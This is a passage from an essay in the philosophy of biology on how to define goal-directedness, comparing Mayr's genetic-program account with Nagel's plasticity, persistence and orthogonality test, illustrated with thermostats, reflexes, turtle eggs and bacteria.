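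Mayr also understates the importance of feedback. A torpedo on a preset course has instructions and a target, but it will miss if the ship turns. Homing equipment does more than improve precision, because it may determine whether the torpedo hits a moving ship at all. Mayr could still say that both torpedoes have the same goal and that the preset one pursues it badly. This is a reasonable use of the word "goal", because people and animals also pursue goals badly.

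### The knee jerk

In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, Nagel (1977) raised several objections to Mayr's test, one of which uses the knee jerk. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches. Sensors in the muscle signal the spinal cord, nerves there make the muscle contract, and the leg kicks. Nagel thought that a program controls this process but that the process has no goal. If he was right, control by a program is not enough to make a process goal-directed. According to Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel denied that the knee jerk has a goal because it lacks persistence.

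In 1992, Mayr responded to the complaint that his test would make reflexes teleonomic. He answered "Why not?" and said that some reflexes, such as the blink, undoubtedly are. He quoted the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that physiologists cannot really understand a reflex until they know its aim. But Mayr treated the knee jerk as an exception. It seemed to him an irrelevant property of certain nerves, just as the heart's sound is irrelevant to how the heart works.

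So Mayr agreed with Nagel that the knee jerk has no goal, and he had to deny that a program in his sense controls it. His checklist does not seem to support this. The nerves that produce the blink no more contain a blueprint of a closed eye than those that produce the knee jerk contain one of a raised leg. Both reflexes therefore have a program if fixed wiring is enough, and neither does if a program needs a separate blueprint. Mayr distinguishes them by asking whether the reflex is useful to the animal, and he invites neurophysiologists to examine other reflexes for "their possible adaptive significance". That is a question about function and evolutionary history, which his definition of a program was supposed to leave aside.

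The example is also weaker than either man realized. The doctor's hammer causes the kick, but the same circuit works when the patient is standing. If her knee starts to buckle, the thigh muscle stretches, and the reflex makes it contract, which helps to straighten the leg. Unlike the sound of the heart, then, the reflex is useful. It also compensates for a disturbance, which is what Nagel meant by persistence. The hammer sets off one part of this correcting process outside its normal setting.

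Nagel could use a better example, such as a computer program that prints random digits until someone unplugs the machine. A program in the ordinary sense controls the printing, yet the printing has no goal. Mayr can fairly reply that this isn't a program in his sense, because it doesn't lead toward any end. But then "program" does not explain goal-directedness unless he can say independently what a blueprint of a goal is.

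### The obscurity of open programs

Nagel also objected to the idea of an open program. Okasha reports that he found it obscure, but in Suppes's account he granted that the general idea is clear and complained only that the distinction between open and closed programs is hard, perhaps impossible, to apply in practice.

Turtle eggs are a difficult case. In many species, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. The egg might take in information about the temperature, or warmth might simply be a condition that affects its development. Mayr says that open programs acquire information through "learning, conditioning, or other experiences", but it is unclear whether an egg's warmth counts as an experience.

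This uncertainty barely weakens Mayr's test. He counts a process as teleonomic whether its program is open or closed, so he can leave some cases undecided. Experiments settle many other cases. For example, if goslings that first meet different objects go on to follow different objects, their program is open in that respect.

Vitale makes the stronger criticism that open programs have no counterpart in computing, where Mayr claimed to have found the idea of a program. In support, Vitale cites the biologist François Jacob's contrast between computer programs, which can change, and the sequence of DNA, which experience cannot alter. But the contrast shows that computer programs can be open. A phone that unlocks by fingerprint arrives with a complete program but no stored fingerprint. The owner supplies the print later, much as the mother goose supplies the gosling with something to follow.

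A more serious problem arises when experience supplies nearly all of the program. Someone who learns chess as an adult inherits neither the goal of checkmate nor the rules for moving a knight. Mayr can say that learning put a program in her brain before the game began, so the program still came first. But "program" then covers any inner state that guides behavior toward a result, including an ordinary intention. The program view would no longer be a clear alternative to the intentional view, and systems would pass the test much more easily. The same problem arises for neural networks, which get nearly all their weights from training.

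### Programs that nobody observes

According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program when judging whether a process is goal-directed. A person on a riverbank sees a salmon leap at a waterfall, fall back and leap again, and concludes that it is trying to get upstream. She has not examined its nervous system or genes, so her judgment must rest on something else. Nagel thought such judgments are generally reliable, so he looked for a definition based on behavior. Suppes reports a related complaint, that the concept of a program plays no part in the usual definition of a goal-directed process.

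Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Doctors recognized measles by its rash before they knew about the virus, but an illness is measles because of the virus, and the rash is only a fallible sign of it. In the same way, people may recognize goal-directedness from behavior even if it consists in control by a program. Mayr himself wrote that biologists infer the existence of a program from behavior, so he could accept everything Nagel says about the riverbank.

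Okasha's reply defeats the objection, but it doesn't show that Mayr is right. Once researchers could detect the measles virus without relying on the rash, doctors could find out that some patients with a similar rash had a different disease. If biologists infer a program only from goal-directed behavior, they can't similarly use it to correct their judgments about which behavior is goal-directed. Saying that the salmon's journey is goal-directed because of a program would then add little to saying that it looks goal-directed. In 1992 Mayr admitted that biologists knew too little about the molecular basis of programs to say much more than that programs are innate or partly innate.

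Better evidence comes from comparisons and experiments. When a gosling imprinted on a goose and another imprinted on Lorenz are in the same yard, each follows whichever it imprinted on, though both can see the goose and the man. Since their surroundings are the same, the difference must be inside the birds, and an experimenter can produce it by choosing what each one meets after hatching. This comes close to changing the number in the thermostat. It is much less clear that a frog's egg contains anything an experimenter could change in the same way, and some biologists and philosophers doubt that its DNA is a program.

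## Whether the genome is a program

Mayr's standard example of a teleonomic process is an egg developing into an adult, so it is a problem for his test if the egg's DNA is not a program. DNA easily meets two of his requirements for a program, since it is material and is in the egg before development begins. It is less clear whether it contains the right kind of coded information, controls development, or includes a blueprint of the adult.

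### The program idea in 1961

Biologists usually trace the idea of a genetic program to two articles from 1961. In June, the French molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a long review of how bacteria regulate the making of proteins. At the end, they speculated about how an embryo's cells can become as different as nerve and liver cells when they all have the same genes. They proposed that some genes control the activity of others. They wrote that the genome contains not only blueprints for single proteins but also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis and the means to control its execution".

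In November, Mayr published an essay on cause and effect in biology. He wrote that the DNA code of a fertilized egg "is the program for the behavior computer of this individual".

Peluffo (2015), in *The "Genetic Program"*, points out that neither article contains the exact phrase "genetic program" or mentions the other. Monod lectured in October 1958 at Harvard, where Mayr worked, but Peluffo found no evidence in the archives that they met. Peluffo concludes that biologists were probably already using the metaphor informally. Thirty years later, Mayr wrote to Jacob that he wished "we had a better history of the concept".

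The word "program" was also ambiguous. Peluffo reports the historian Michel Morange's suggestion that Jacob and Monod may have meant a planned series of events, like the steps in launching a rocket. Such a schedule only describes what will happen, whereas a computer program helps make it happen, and Mayr's test requires the program to be a cause. Embryos do develop in a regular order, but as Mitchell and Cheney point out in *The Genomic Code* (2024), a genetic program is supposed to explain that order.

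### What the genetic code specifies

A DNA chain contains four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into a similar molecule, RNA, and reads the copy three bases at a time. Nearly every triplet stands for one amino acid (GGC stands for glycine, for example), and the rest mark the end of the protein. There are 64 triplets but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one triplet. According to *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, the term "genetic code" is now simply a label for this mapping from triplets to amino acids.

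DNA contains coded information in a clear sense, because its base triplets stand for amino acids, and a river valley has nothing like this. Mitchell and Cheney accept that a gene is literally a kind of blueprint for a protein, but no triplet stands for a body part such as a finger. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, in *Genes, Genomes, and Codes*, warns against sliding from the code for amino acids to a supposed code for the whole organism. Mayr risked this mistake in 1961 by using "code" and "program" interchangeably.

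The shape of a limb depends on which cells make which proteins, when, and in what amounts. DNA affects this through binding sites, short stretches where proteins attach and make a gene more or less active. Mitchell and Cheney argue that these sites encode only how strongly particular molecules stick to them. The embryo also reuses the same proteins in different places and combinations, so a binding site has no fixed meaning such as "thumb".

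A rough calculation shows that DNA can't be a cell-by-cell plan. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can hold 2 bits because there are four possible bases. That gives about 6 billion bits, while an adult has roughly 30 trillion cells, or about 5,000 for every bit. The genome could still be a program, since a few lines of computer code can print millions of digits of pi, but most of the detail has to arise during development.

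### The case against a genetic program

An engineer can find the target temperature in a thermostat's memory, but nobody can find a description of a frog in a frog's egg. According to Mitchell and Cheney, the genome contains no direct information about the endpoint of development. A blueprint has a separate part for each part of the building, but most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic variants affect several traits. Even Jacob said in a 1979 television interview, quoted by Peluffo, that human chromosomes contain instructions for making a child but not a full description of one. He added that biologists had no idea what language the instructions were in.

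Critics also doubt that DNA controls development. Mayr approvingly quoted the biologist Max Delbrück, who compared DNA to Aristotle's "unmoved mover", which causes change without itself changing. Nahas connects this with an older disagreement about whether DNA only stores information or also acts on it. DNA does very little by itself. Proteins copy it, and other proteins affect which genes get copied. Keller therefore suggested in 2000 that one could treat the cell as the program and the DNA as its data. *Biophysics and systems biology* similarly describes DNA as a database, because much of the logic of living things is outside it. Keeping the program metaphor would mean extending the program to the rest of the organism.

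Computer programs also do nothing without a computer, and in Jacob and Monod's analogy the organism was the computer. But a computer is complete before it runs a program, while as it develops, an embryo makes much of the machinery that reads its DNA. In Mitchell and Cheney's account, the egg starts with proteins from the mother and DNA packed so that proteins can reach only some binding sites. As cells divide and specialize, they make new proteins and change the packing, which brings other stretches of DNA into use. A gene's effect on the tenth day may therefore depend on a kind of cell that did not exist when development began.

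This objection is not decisive. The mother's own genome guided the making of the egg's proteins, as Mitchell and Cheney note, and computers routinely use a small program to load a larger one. But the objection shows that DNA has its effects only in combination with a suitable cell.

Gene activity often depends on the environment. For this reason Okasha, citing the biologists Stuart Newman and Scott Gilbert among others, calls the idea that the genome is a program for development "highly doubtful". Supporters of developmental systems theory go further and regard the genome as one of several resources that an organism inherits, along with the cell, the environment and sometimes culture. They deny that any of these is privileged.

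### Turtle eggs

The red-eared slider, a North American turtle, is a good test of these claims. When researchers keep its eggs at 26 degrees, nearly all the hatchlings are male, and at 31 degrees nearly all are female. Temperature has this effect during roughly the middle third of incubation, when the embryo's sex organs can still become either testes or ovaries.

In a cool egg, cells in these organs make a lot of an enzyme called KDM6B. The enzyme removes chemical marks from the proteins that DNA winds around, near a gene called *Dmrt1*. This makes the gene more active, and testes form. In a warm egg, the cells make less of the enzyme, *Dmrt1* stays less active, and ovaries form. When researchers reduced the enzyme in cool eggs, most of the surviving embryos developed as females.

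The turtle is a problem for Mayr because he held that the goal is in the program from the start. Two eggs with identical DNA could become a male and a female at different nest temperatures, so the DNA doesn't determine which sex is the goal. The temperature helps determine the outcome, rather than merely starting a process whose outcome is already fixed.

Warm sand, however, contains no instructions for building an ovary. Warm nests produce females in slider turtles but males in the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand, so the difference must lie in what the two species inherit. The slider's egg seems to contain a rule with two branches, and the temperature determines which one it follows.

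This also counts against treating all inherited resources as equal. Within the range that embryos survive, temperature mainly switches between two outcomes that are already available, whereas changes in DNA can alter almost any feature of a turtle. But the comparison with the tuatara doesn't show that the rule is in the DNA alone, because the two species' eggs also differ in other ways.

### Programs that respond to their surroundings

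Defenders of the genetic program reply that its critics have too narrow an idea of programs. The biologist Fred Nijhout argued in 1990 that a program must contain information about the order of events. In 2014 the philosopher Ronald Planer objected that a cell has no set order for carrying out genetic instructions, so the supposed program has no beginning, middle or end. Planer did not reject the idea entirely. A year earlier, he had argued in *The genome and the stored program concept* that it partly applies to genomes.

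Calcott (2020), in *A Roomful of Robovacs*, replies that these requirements fit only "batch" programs, which take an input, go through a series of steps and deliver a result. A word processor is also a program, but it has no fixed series of steps because the user decides what happens next. A robot vacuum cleaner works without a user or a plan of the house, and its path results from how its program responds to each wall and chair.

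Calcott then imagines many robots that run copies of one program and respond to each other. Engineers have built flying robots that get into formation this way, without a leader. Calcott compares the robots to the cells of a developing animal, which all contain copies of the same DNA. In this analogy, a limb corresponds to the formation, which arises from the program although no robot has a picture of it.

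Capraru, in *Making sense of 'genetic programs'*, gives a more exact account. Computer scientists use the term "production system" for a set of IF–THEN rules that share a memory. Each rule takes effect whenever its condition is met, so the order in which a programmer lists the rules makes no difference. Capraru argues that genetic programs work like this, and takes an example from the bacterium *E. coli*, which uses the sugar lactose when it is short of glucose:

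IF glucose is low AND lactose is present, THEN make the proteins for using lactose.

Two proteins carry out this rule. When glucose is low, an activator attaches to the DNA near the lactose genes and helps the cell copy them. A repressor normally blocks the copying, but when lactose enters the cell, a substance made from it attaches to the repressor and weakens its hold on the DNA. Gene activity varies by degree rather than simply switching on or off. It falls by 95 percent when the repressor occupies only its main site, and by more than 99.9 percent when the repressor also occupies one of two other sites and the DNA forms a loop.

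This answers the objection about the environment well, because lactose is an input to the rule, as temperature is in the turtle. But some of Capraru's rules describe what proteins do, such as how the repressor attaches to the substance made from lactose. Capraru therefore prefers the name "biomolecular programs", and so concedes the critics' point that the program is not only in the DNA.

The IF–THEN form is also weak evidence of a program by itself. "If nothing supports a stone, then it falls" has the same form, and a falling stone has no program. Better evidence is that biologists can change the rule, as they routinely do by putting a different gene under the control of the lactose switch. The bacterium then makes the new protein when lactose is present. Since the link between lactose and a particular gene depends on how the DNA is arranged, and not on the laws of chemistry alone, the case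 that DNA contains instructions is much stronger than the case that a valley does.

This account is harder to extend from one switch to a whole embryo. Mitchell and Cheney say the lactose genes are unusual because their activity is nearly all-or-nothing, while the activity of most genes varies by degrees and with considerable randomness. They instead compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images, say of horses, into a short list of numbers and then expands such lists into new images. No single number has to represent a leg or a mane. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing and the embryo's cells do the expanding.

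Mitchell and Cheney also use a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball representing a cell rolls down a landscape into one of several valleys, which represent cell types. Underneath, ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes, pull the surface into shape. This landscape is awkwardly similar to the river valley that Mayr had to exclude. Unlike a real valley, it has a separate set of pegs that organisms copy and pass on, but it has no separate specification of where the ball should end up.

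### What remains of Mayr's test

If the genome is not a program, Mayr loses his standard example and would have to withdraw his claim, which Peluffo quotes from a 1982 book, that genetic programs control "all manifestations of development and life". He could still apply his test to behavior that depends on somatic programs, such as a gosling following whatever it imprinted on. His answer to the problem of backward causation would still work, because it requires only a material cause that comes first. Okasha suggests keeping this part of Mayr's view but replacing the program with an inner representation of the goal.

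If Calcott and Capraru are right, Mayr can still count a frog's egg as goal-directed, but only if he stops requiring a program to be a blueprint. Their view is the more plausible one, because the objections are mostly to the idea of a self-sufficient list of instructions, which they don't defend. But it leaves Mayr without a way to identify the goal. A robot vacuum cleaner's rules may cover only actions such as turning and slowing down, without specifying a clean floor. People know that its goal is cleaning because they know what its designers wanted. For a frog's egg, the nearest equivalent to the designers is natural selection, but Mayr can't appeal to it because he insisted that a program's origin has no place in its definition.

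He could instead look at how the embryo responds to disturbance. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a newt embryo, each can often grow into a complete, smaller newt. This is good evidence that development is directed at a whole animal, but it is the kind of evidence Nagel's test uses.

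## Testing for plasticity and persistence

Nagel's test applies easily to the divided newt embryo. The experimenter doesn't need to find a blueprint in the egg, know how newts evolved or ask what a designer wanted. Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness* that, on a view like Nagel's, a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed. Tugby also cites a 1950 remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon could turn out to be organized to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

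Nagel published an early version of his analysis in 1953 and a fuller one in chapter 12 of *The Structure of Science* (1961). He used symbols because he wanted a definition that covered both organisms and machines without mentioning purposes.

### Nagel's procedure

Tugby (2024), in the book *Teleology*, sets out the 1961 analysis, which an investigator could follow in five steps:

1. Choose a system, S, and distinguish it from its environment, E.
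2. Name a state, G, that S is in or could reach.
3. List the parts of S that affect whether G occurs. Nagel wrote their conditions as Ax, By, Cz and so on, where the capital letter stands for the part and the small letter for the condition it is in. These are the state variables, and the combination (AxByCz) is the state of the whole system at a given moment.
4. Find a change in one variable that would take S out of G if the other variables stayed the same. Nagel called this a "primary variation".
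5. Find out whether the parts then change in such a way that S is in G at some later time, or at least on its way there.

If they do, S is "directively organized" (Nagel's technical term for goal-directed) with respect to G. The variables don't have to be numbers; one could be whether a valve is open or shut. Disturbances can also come from outside the system, so Nagel includes another variable, Fw, for the state of the environment.

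The investigator can follow these steps without knowing in advance that G is a goal. She can propose any state and see whether the system passes. This avoids the circle in Mayr's definition, which explained goals and programs in terms of each other. Nagel concluded that explanations by goals differ from ordinary causal explanations mainly in emphasis. "The heater came on in order to keep the room warm" emphasizes the result, while "the heater came on because the room had cooled" emphasizes what came before.

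The definition does not specify which mechanism produces the compensating changes. The procedure still requires more than the approach of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who examined only an object's inputs and outputs. An investigator can disturb a system and see whether it recovers without knowing anything about its inside, but she has to identify its parts to complete the third step.

### A room at 20 degrees

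A thermostat shows how the steps work with numbers. Suppose that a room loses k kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. If the room is at T degrees and the outside air is at O degrees, the room loses k(T − O) kilowatts. Its temperature is steady when the heater supplies exactly that much. If the heater's output is u kilowatts, then u = k(T − O), and therefore

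T = O + u/k.

The system is a room with its heater and thermostat, and G is a room temperature of 20 degrees. Let k be 0.1 kilowatts per degree, and let the heater supply anything from 0 to 4 kilowatts. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heater has to supply 2 kilowatts to maintain G.

Now the outside temperature falls to −10. To find out whether this is a primary variation, the investigator holds the heater at 2 kilowatts and calculates what would happen:

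T = −10 + 2/0.1 = 10.

The room would cool from 20 degrees to 10, so the change does threaten G. If the thermostat is working, however, it raises the heater's output to 3 kilowatts, and the room stays at 20. (An ordinary thermostat only switches a heater on and off, so these outputs are averages. A 4-kilowatt heater would run half the time at first, and then three quarters of the time.)

The thermostat can keep the room at 20 degrees only when the outside temperature, O, is between −20 and 20. This requires an output of 0.1(20 − O) kilowatts, and the heater can supply only 0 to 4. When it is −25 outside, the heater runs constantly and the room settles at 15. When it is 30 outside, the heater stays off and the room warms to 30, because the heater can't cool it.

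A disturbance can also begin inside the system. Suppose someone opens a window, which doubles k to 0.2. If it is 0 degrees outside and the heater stays at 2 kilowatts, the room cools to 10 degrees. The thermostat can prevent this by raising the output to 4 kilowatts. But if the window is open when it is −10 outside, the room needs 6 kilowatts, and with only 4 it settles at 10 degrees. The system can handle the cold or the open window, but not both. An investigator who tests one disturbance at a time would therefore overestimate how much the system can handle.

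### Two marks of a goal-directed system

Nagel later summed up goal-directed behavior as plasticity (reaching the goal G by different paths or from different starting points) and persistence (compensating for disturbances, within limits).

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite had already used the idea of plasticity to explain teleology in 1947, and Kodaj (2023) bases a definition on it in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. Kodaj's example is a hungry rat in a maze with food at the center. The rat's behavior is plastic because it finds the food from any entrance, and persistent because it climbs over a hurdle in its way and takes another route if someone blocks a passage.

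According to Tugby, Braithwaite counted different surroundings, as well as different positions in the same surroundings, as different starting points. In this broader sense, the thermostat's behavior is plastic because it can bring a cold room to 20 degrees on a mild day or a freezing one. The difference between plasticity and persistence is then largely one of timing. The rat's detour to the food shows plasticity if a passage was blocked before the rat set out, and persistence if someone blocked the passage during the run.

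Woodfield objected that anyone can make a behavior look plastic by describing its beginnings in more detail than its end. For example, a defective rat may find the food from only one entrance, but if moving a single molecule in the maze counts as a new starting point, the rat succeeds from millions of them. Kodaj replies that the investigator must describe the beginning and the end at the same level of detail.

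This is reasonable, but it may be hard to say what counts as the same level of detail when the beginning is a position in a maze and the end is a full stomach. Nagel's fourth step suggests a better reply, which is to count two starting points as different only if the movements that lead to the food from one would fail from the other. A rat that enters from the north has to turn where a rat from the south goes straight, but moving a molecule doesn't change the route.

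A system can also have one of the two properties without the other. If it is 0 degrees outside, a room with no thermostat and a heater that always supplies 2 kilowatts settles at 20 degrees, whether it starts at 5 or 35. It reaches the same state from many starting points, but doesn't keep to that state when the outside temperature changes. Another room's heater has an outdoor sensor but no indoor sensor, and supplies 0.1(20 − O) kilowatts, where O is the outside temperature. The table shows the temperatures at which three rooms settle after different disturbances, if each starts at 20 degrees with an outside temperature of 0.

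| Heating | A burst of cold air enters | Outside air falls to −10 | An open window doubles k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 kilowatts | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdoor sensor | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Thermostat | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The outdoor sensor makes up for cold weather without any feedback from the room. Rosenblueth and his colleagues would not have called its behavior teleological, since the heater never responds to its own margin of error. By Nagel's definition, the system can count as goal-directed with respect to changes in the weather but not with respect to open windows. An investigator who tested only changes in the weather could not distinguish it from a thermostat.

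### Water in the blood

Nagel's example in 1977 was the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 percent water. (The figure fits plasma, the liquid part of blood, better than whole blood, which is about 80 percent water.) According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the system has two main parts: the muscles add water to the blood, and the kidneys take it out. When an animal drinks, the proportion of water starts to rise, and the kidneys and muscles change their rates to bring it down. When the animal sweats, the rates change in the opposite direction.

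Suppose a person has 3 liters of plasma, of which 2.7 liters, or 90 percent, are water. If a drink added 0.3 liters and everything else stayed the same, the water content would rise to 3.0/3.3, or about 91 percent. The drink is therefore a primary variation, and the changes in the kidneys and muscles compensate for it. In reality, much of the water would soon pass into other tissues, but the calculation illustrates what the fourth step requires.

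The result depends on how precisely the investigator specifies G. If G is a water content within half a percentage point of 90, the drink threatens it. If G is anything between 85 and 95 percent, the drink is not a disturbance, because the blood would have to retain 3 extra liters to reach the upper limit. A vague goal is easy to maintain, so a system may appear to persist when nothing has tested it. But some tolerance is necessary because real systems fluctuate. Bedau notes that defenders of this approach require only that a system hover around its goal or get gradually closer to it.

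The example also shows how a system can reach one state by different paths. The amount of water in the blood is steady when

water drunk + water from the muscles = water removed by the kidneys + water lost as sweat,

with each quantity measured in liters per hour. Suppose the person begins to lose an extra 0.2 liters an hour as sweat and doesn't drink more. The kidneys could remove 0.2 liters less, the muscles could release 0.2 liters more, or each could change by 0.1. All three adjustments keep the balance.

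Nagel's description leaves out much of the physiology. When an animal is short of water, its brain releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain more, and also makes the animal thirsty. Omitting thirst matters for the test because the kidneys can only slow the loss of water and the muscles have a limited supply. A system consisting only of these organs will fail after some days without water, whereas the whole animal can walk to a stream and drink, so it can cope with much more.

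### Measuring goal-directedness

Any threshold for how many disturbances a system must cope with to count as goal-directed would be arbitrary. Tugby reports that Braithwaite and Nagel both treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree. According to Nagel, a system is more directively organized the more inclusive the range of primary variations it can compensate for.

Comparing the ranges of disturbances that two systems can cope with gives a clear answer when one range contains the other. A thermostat with a 2-kilowatt heater can keep a room at 20 degrees when it is between 0 and 20 outside. With a 4-kilowatt heater it can do so down to -20, so that system is more directively organized. An air conditioner that can remove up to 2 kilowatts of heat but can't supply any copes with outside temperatures from 20 to 40. Neither it nor the 4-kilowatt heater covers the other's range. The heater's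 range is twice as wide, but the heater would be useless in Singapore, where it is nearly always warmer than 20 degrees. To compare the two, an investigator has to decide which disturbances matter.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) tried to replace such comparisons with measurements. They created one score for plasticity and another for persistence, and applied both to a bacterium and a human.

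They defined persistence as a bias toward the goal. An observer records N moves and counts the number, g, that bring the subject closer to the goal. Some moves would do this by chance, so the formula subtracts R, the proportion of good moves to expect from a subject moving at random:

P = (g/N − R)/(1 − R).

Random movement gives a score of 0, and movement that always approaches the goal gives 1. On an open line, where a random move is equally likely to go either way, R is 0.5. Near a wall, R may be higher because the wall blocks some of the moves that lead away from the goal.

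Their measure of plasticity is based on path length. Reaching the goal from different starting points is not enough to show plasticity, because a random walker on an unbounded line or plane will also reach it eventually. They plotted path length against starting distance from the goal, fitted a straight line with slope s, and defined plasticity as Q = 1/s. A subject that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimeter of distance adds 5 centimeters to the path, plasticity is 0.2.

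Lee and McShea used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a high concentration of a chemical attractant at one end and none at the other. The recordings gave each bacterium's position every half second. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction, and its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. In most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, so only about 52 in 100 moves went toward the attractant. For plasticity, they drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and got a score of 0.71. When they moved the line to a place with a higher concentration, the score fell to 0.50.

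The human subject searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving one finger along a grid of 17 by 9 points. Lee and McShea repeated the search 40 times with the source in different places. On average, the subject first felt the heat about 10 centimeters from the source. Persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances, and was significantly higher within 10 centimeters than beyond. Plasticity was only 0.18, because the subject wandered over much of the plate before feeling the heat. Persistence was above zero even out of range of the heat, probably because the subject avoided the edges and looked in places not yet searched.

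Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria combined low persistence with high plasticity and the human did the reverse. They warn that the scores don't show that people are more persistent than bacteria, because the tasks were so different.

The evidence that the two scores are independent is weaker than it looks. Suppose a subject moves along a line in equal steps, with the same bias everywhere. If its persistence is P, each step brings it an average of P steps closer to the goal. From d steps away, it needs d/P steps on average, so the slope is 1/P and Q equals P. The two scores can differ only if the steps vary in length or the bias varies from place to place. Lee and McShea imagine such a case, in which one person approaches a goal in constant tiny zigzags and another mostly dawdles but occasionally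 heads straight for it.

Bacteria take longer runs toward an attractant than away from it, so some of the difference between their scores may be real. But a persistence of 0.04 would suggest a slope of about 25 in the simple case, and the measured slopes were 1.4 and 2.0. Much of this gap probably comes from sampling, because Lee and McShea could measure plasticity only for bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them. The bacteria they left out included those that wandered the most, so the paths they measured must have been unusually direct, though they saw no reason to expect a systematic bias.

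The measures also differ from Nagel's test in that the observer never has to disturb anything. Lee and McShea hold that it doesn't matter what disturbed the subject, because persistence is its tendency to move toward the goal from wherever it is. By this standard, a stone falling down a well gets the highest possible scores, since every move brings it closer to the bottom and its path is exactly as long as the well is deep. The observer could treat gravity as a background force and correct for it, but then R is 1 and the formula gives no value. Lee and McShea accept that their scores can't identify goal-directed systems, and offer them only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. For such systems, the scores can show, for example, whether the same bacteria follow one chemical more persistently than another.

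*Mind Everywhere*, a recent framework for goal-directedness in biology, divides the properties differently. It lists persistence and plasticity among several marks of a goal-directed agent, but treats having several ways to reach a goal as a separate mark, called diversity. For example, a newt's cells can build a kidney tubule either by communicating with each other or by bending. Nagel would have counted this as plasticity. The separate label is somewhat useful, because a torpedo may reach a ship from any direction and still have only one way of steering.

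### How the investigator's choices affect the verdict

An investigator has to choose the system's boundary before applying the test, and the choice can change the result. If the system is only the air in the room, the heater is part of the environment. The air still stays at 20 degrees when the weather turns cold, but no part of the air compensates for the cold, so the air is not directively organized. If the system includes the owner, it can recover even from a broken heater, because the owner will have it repaired.

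The choice of G matters just as much. Mayr complained that a test based on persistence would make rivers teleological. Kodaj denies that a waterfall passes, because if someone diverts the river upstream, it won't curve back and go over the same cliff. That is true if G is going over that particular cliff, but if G is reaching the ocean, the river comes much closer to passing. A dammed river, for example, may rise until it spills over the top. Kodaj's argument therefore rules out the waterfall but not Mayr's river.

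Nagel accepted that such choices affect the result. In the 1961 passage about natural places, which Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel acknowledged that one system might be classified differently "depending on the perspective from which it is viewed" and on the assumptions people make when analyzing it.

The test is still objective, because once an investigator has specified the system, the goal state and the disturbances, experiments can settle whether the system compensates. Whether a 2-kilowatt heater will keep the room warm at −10, for example, doesn't depend on her preferences. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but each measurement has a correct answer.

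The more serious problem is that, without some restriction on these choices, nearly everything might pass under some description. Nagel did say that G should be distinctive of the system, but reaching a low place is fairly distinctive of rivers. The list of variables causes similar trouble. Suppose the room with the fixed heater drops from 20 degrees to 15 after a burst of cold air. The room now loses 1.5 kilowatts instead of 2, so the heater gradually warms it to 20 again. If the investigator lists heat loss as a separate variable, she can describe its fall as a compensating change, and a room with no thermostat passes the test for that disturbance. But the heat loss fell only because the room had cooled, as physical law requires. Nagel required the variables to be independent of one another to exclude cases like this.

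## Testing for orthogonality

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom. If someone flicks it, it returns. It seems to have both plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. A pendulum that settles again after a gust of wind raises the same difficulty. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because many systems that return to a steady state look goal-directed by Nagel's two marks.

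Nagel admitted that the marks fit "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought that if all of those counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

Bedau gives good reasons to reject the idea that such a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Undiscovered species have goals that nobody has ever taken an interest in, and a child doesn't give the marble a goal by badly wanting it to stop at the bottom. Nagel instead added a third requirement, orthogonality, which he took from Gerd Sommerhoff.

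### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In his 1950 book *Analytical Biology*, Sommerhoff tried to state exactly what makes a response appropriate to its circumstances. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, sets out his answer, which has four elements:

- The **coenetic variable** (from the Greek for "common") is an earlier condition, at time t₀, that affects both the response and the circumstances.
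- The **response**, R, is what the system does at a later time, t₁.
- The **circumstances**, E, are what the response has to match, also at t₁.
- The **focal condition**, G, is the result at t₂, and corresponds to Nagel's goal state.

R and E are "directively correlated" with respect to G if a change in the coenetic variable would change them both, and if they lead to G when, and only when, they match. On a hot day, for instance, the heat tends to warm the inside of a person's body and also makes her sweat more. If the sweating matches the warming, her temperature stays normal.

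Wallenmaier's other example is an anti-aircraft gun. Suppose an aircraft can approach on either of two courses, and the gun has to point at 30 degrees to hit it on the first and at 40 degrees on the second. The aircraft's movement when the gun's sensor detects it is the coenetic variable, because it affects both where the aircraft goes next and where the gun points.

| | Gun at 30 degrees | Gun at 40 degrees |
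|---|---|---|
| First course | hit | miss |
| Second course | miss | hit |

A working gun produces only the two hits, but the misses must also be possible, or it would mean nothing to say that only matching pairs lead to G. They are possible because someone could clamp the gun at 30 degrees while the aircraft flies the second course. Sommerhoff's definition therefore already requires that R and E can vary separately. Nagel wrote in 1961 that his own analysis was "heavily indebted" to Sommerhoff's book.

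### Setting the variables separately

Nagel requires that, within limits, any value of one variable at a given moment be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. A heated room meets this requirement. If the owner disconnects the thermostat and works the heater by hand, she can run it at full power in a hot room or leave it off in a freezing one. No law of physics prevents either, since the heater's output depends on the temperature only through the thermostat's wiring.

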